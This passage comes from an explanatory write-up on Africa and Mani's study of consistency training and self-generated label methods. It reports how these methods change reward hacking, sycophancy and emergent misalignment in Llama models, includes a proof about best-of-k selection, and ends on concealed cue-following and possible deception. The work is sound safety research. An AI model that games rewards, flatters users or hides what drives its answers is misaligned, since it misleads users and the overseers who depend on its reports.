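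|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −7.1 | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −0.8 | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +1.2 | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | −0.7 | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT and BCT greatly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but raised average sycophancy. The evidence for this increase is stronger for ACT, which reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, a result that could easily be due to chance.

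The large reductions may partly reflect damage to the models. On MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%, models averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the label methods. A model that can barely do a task also has trouble cheating at it. Such damage matters less for the emergent misalignment score, because Africa and Mani excluded incoherent answers from it. But the MMLU figures are doubtful, because the same 482 runs of the label methods average about 52% when the paper groups them by method and 33% when it groups them by model.

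### Why sycophancy rose here and fell elsewhere

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in earlier studies, and Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary chat models, which usually gave good responses to the reference prompt, so training the cued responses to match them helped. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, and their responses to reference prompts often contained the fault, so matching those responses reinforces it.

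The explanation is plausible, but the paper's example of a training pair doesn't fit it well. The cued prompt suggests 14 as the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and asks whether that is right, while the reference prompt just asks for the divisor, with no guess for the model to agree with. The training may also have matched largely unrelated states or probabilities, because both losses line up the ends of the two prompts, and these two end in different words.

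Results from two versions of Llama 3.1 8B provide some evidence that a model's earlier training matters. The five label methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base model but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Developers who start from an ordinary chat model may therefore face less risk than the overall averages suggest.

### Does choosing the best response spread the fault?

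Africa and Mani also derive a condition for methods that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ is faulty:

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, keeping the highest-scoring of $k$ responses gives a fault rate at least as high as picking one at random, and increasing $k$ can't lower it. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, selection can't increase the fault rate.

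The proof compares the highest of $k$ independent scores with a single score. If a single score is at most $t$ with probability $F(t)$, all $k$ scores are at most $t$ with probability $F(t)^k$, which is never larger than $F(t)$. The highest score therefore tends to be higher than a single one. The fault rate after selection is the average of $\eta$ at the highest score, so selection raises it if $\eta$ increases with the score and lowers it if $\eta$ decreases.

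For example, suppose half of a model's responses score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring responses are faulty but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. A single response is faulty 50% of the time. If the highest-scoring of three responses is chosen, it has a high score with probability 7/8, so it is faulty with probability $\tfrac78 \times 0.6 + \tfrac18 \times 0.4 = 0.575$. If the two fault rates were equal, selection would not change the probability of a fault.

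In the experiments, $\eta$ varied by less than 10 points for most combinations of method and fault. For diverse decoding and reward hacking in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, it ranged from 47% to 56%, so selection could change the fault rate by at most about 9 points. Yet the label methods raised reward hacking by an average of 23.0 points in the two 70-billion-parameter models.

Varying the number of responses also counted against selection as the main cause. In Llama 3.1 8B, Africa and Mani measured the change in reward hacking, in points, for three of the methods:

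| Responses to choose from | Self-confidence | Diverse decoding | Self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17.1 | −14.6 | −22.0 |
| 4 | −19.5 | +4.9 | −7.3 |
| 16 | −9.8 | −9.8 | −7.3 |

With only one response, the method has nothing to select, but reward hacking fell by about as much as with four or sixteen, or by more. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably a shift in the training text. The labels differ overall from what the model would normally write, so fine-tuning on them changes its behaviour whichever response the method picks. They say a full causal explanation is still missing.

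### What plain self-training explains

The self-training control supports this conclusion for reward hacking. It lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points without any scoring or selection, compared with an average of 9.1 points for the five label methods. But self-training doesn't explain the full effect of diverse decoding and BCT, which lowered reward hacking by 29 and 34 points more in matched runs.

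Plain self-training hardly changed sycophancy on average, so Africa and Mani attribute its rise under the label methods to scoring and selection. The results for individual methods don't fit that explanation well. Self-refinement and self-rewarding raised sycophancy the most, by 7.8 and 6.0 points, but neither chooses among several responses in the main experiments. Diverse decoding does, and it lowered sycophancy by 1.7 points. In matched runs, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than self-training did. The way the text was generated may also explain part of the difference, because the self-training control picked the most probable token at each step, while most of the label methods sampled at random.

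Africa and Mani suggest that training suppresses brittle faults, which change with small differences in the prompt, and strengthens coherent ones, which stay the same. As evidence, they compared labels from an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model on identical prompts. The labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this comparison measures differences between two models, whereas the claim is about how one model responds to different prompts.

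Model size also seems to matter. In all ten runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose and emergent misalignment fell. Reward hacking had usually fallen in smaller models. Africa and Mani speculate that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the behavior more stable. They ran each combination only once at that size, so these results are preliminary.

### Checks before and after training

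Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy and other stable faults before consistency training, for instance with supervised examples of good behaviour. They also advise against treating more candidate responses as a safeguard, because the highest-scoring response is often at least as faulty as the rest.

They also recommend testing for harmful behaviour both before and after consistency training, on a model of the size the developer will deploy. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests in which lower scores are safer, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. A model can therefore improve on the fault a developer set out to reduce while becoming somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests.

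These tests should include the reference prompt on its own, with correct answers or human judgements to compare against. To check for concealment, a developer can measure, before and after training, how often the model mentions the cues it still follows.

Africa and Mani did not test deliberate deception, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. They expect such deception to be a coherent fault, the kind they say consistency training tends to strengthen.
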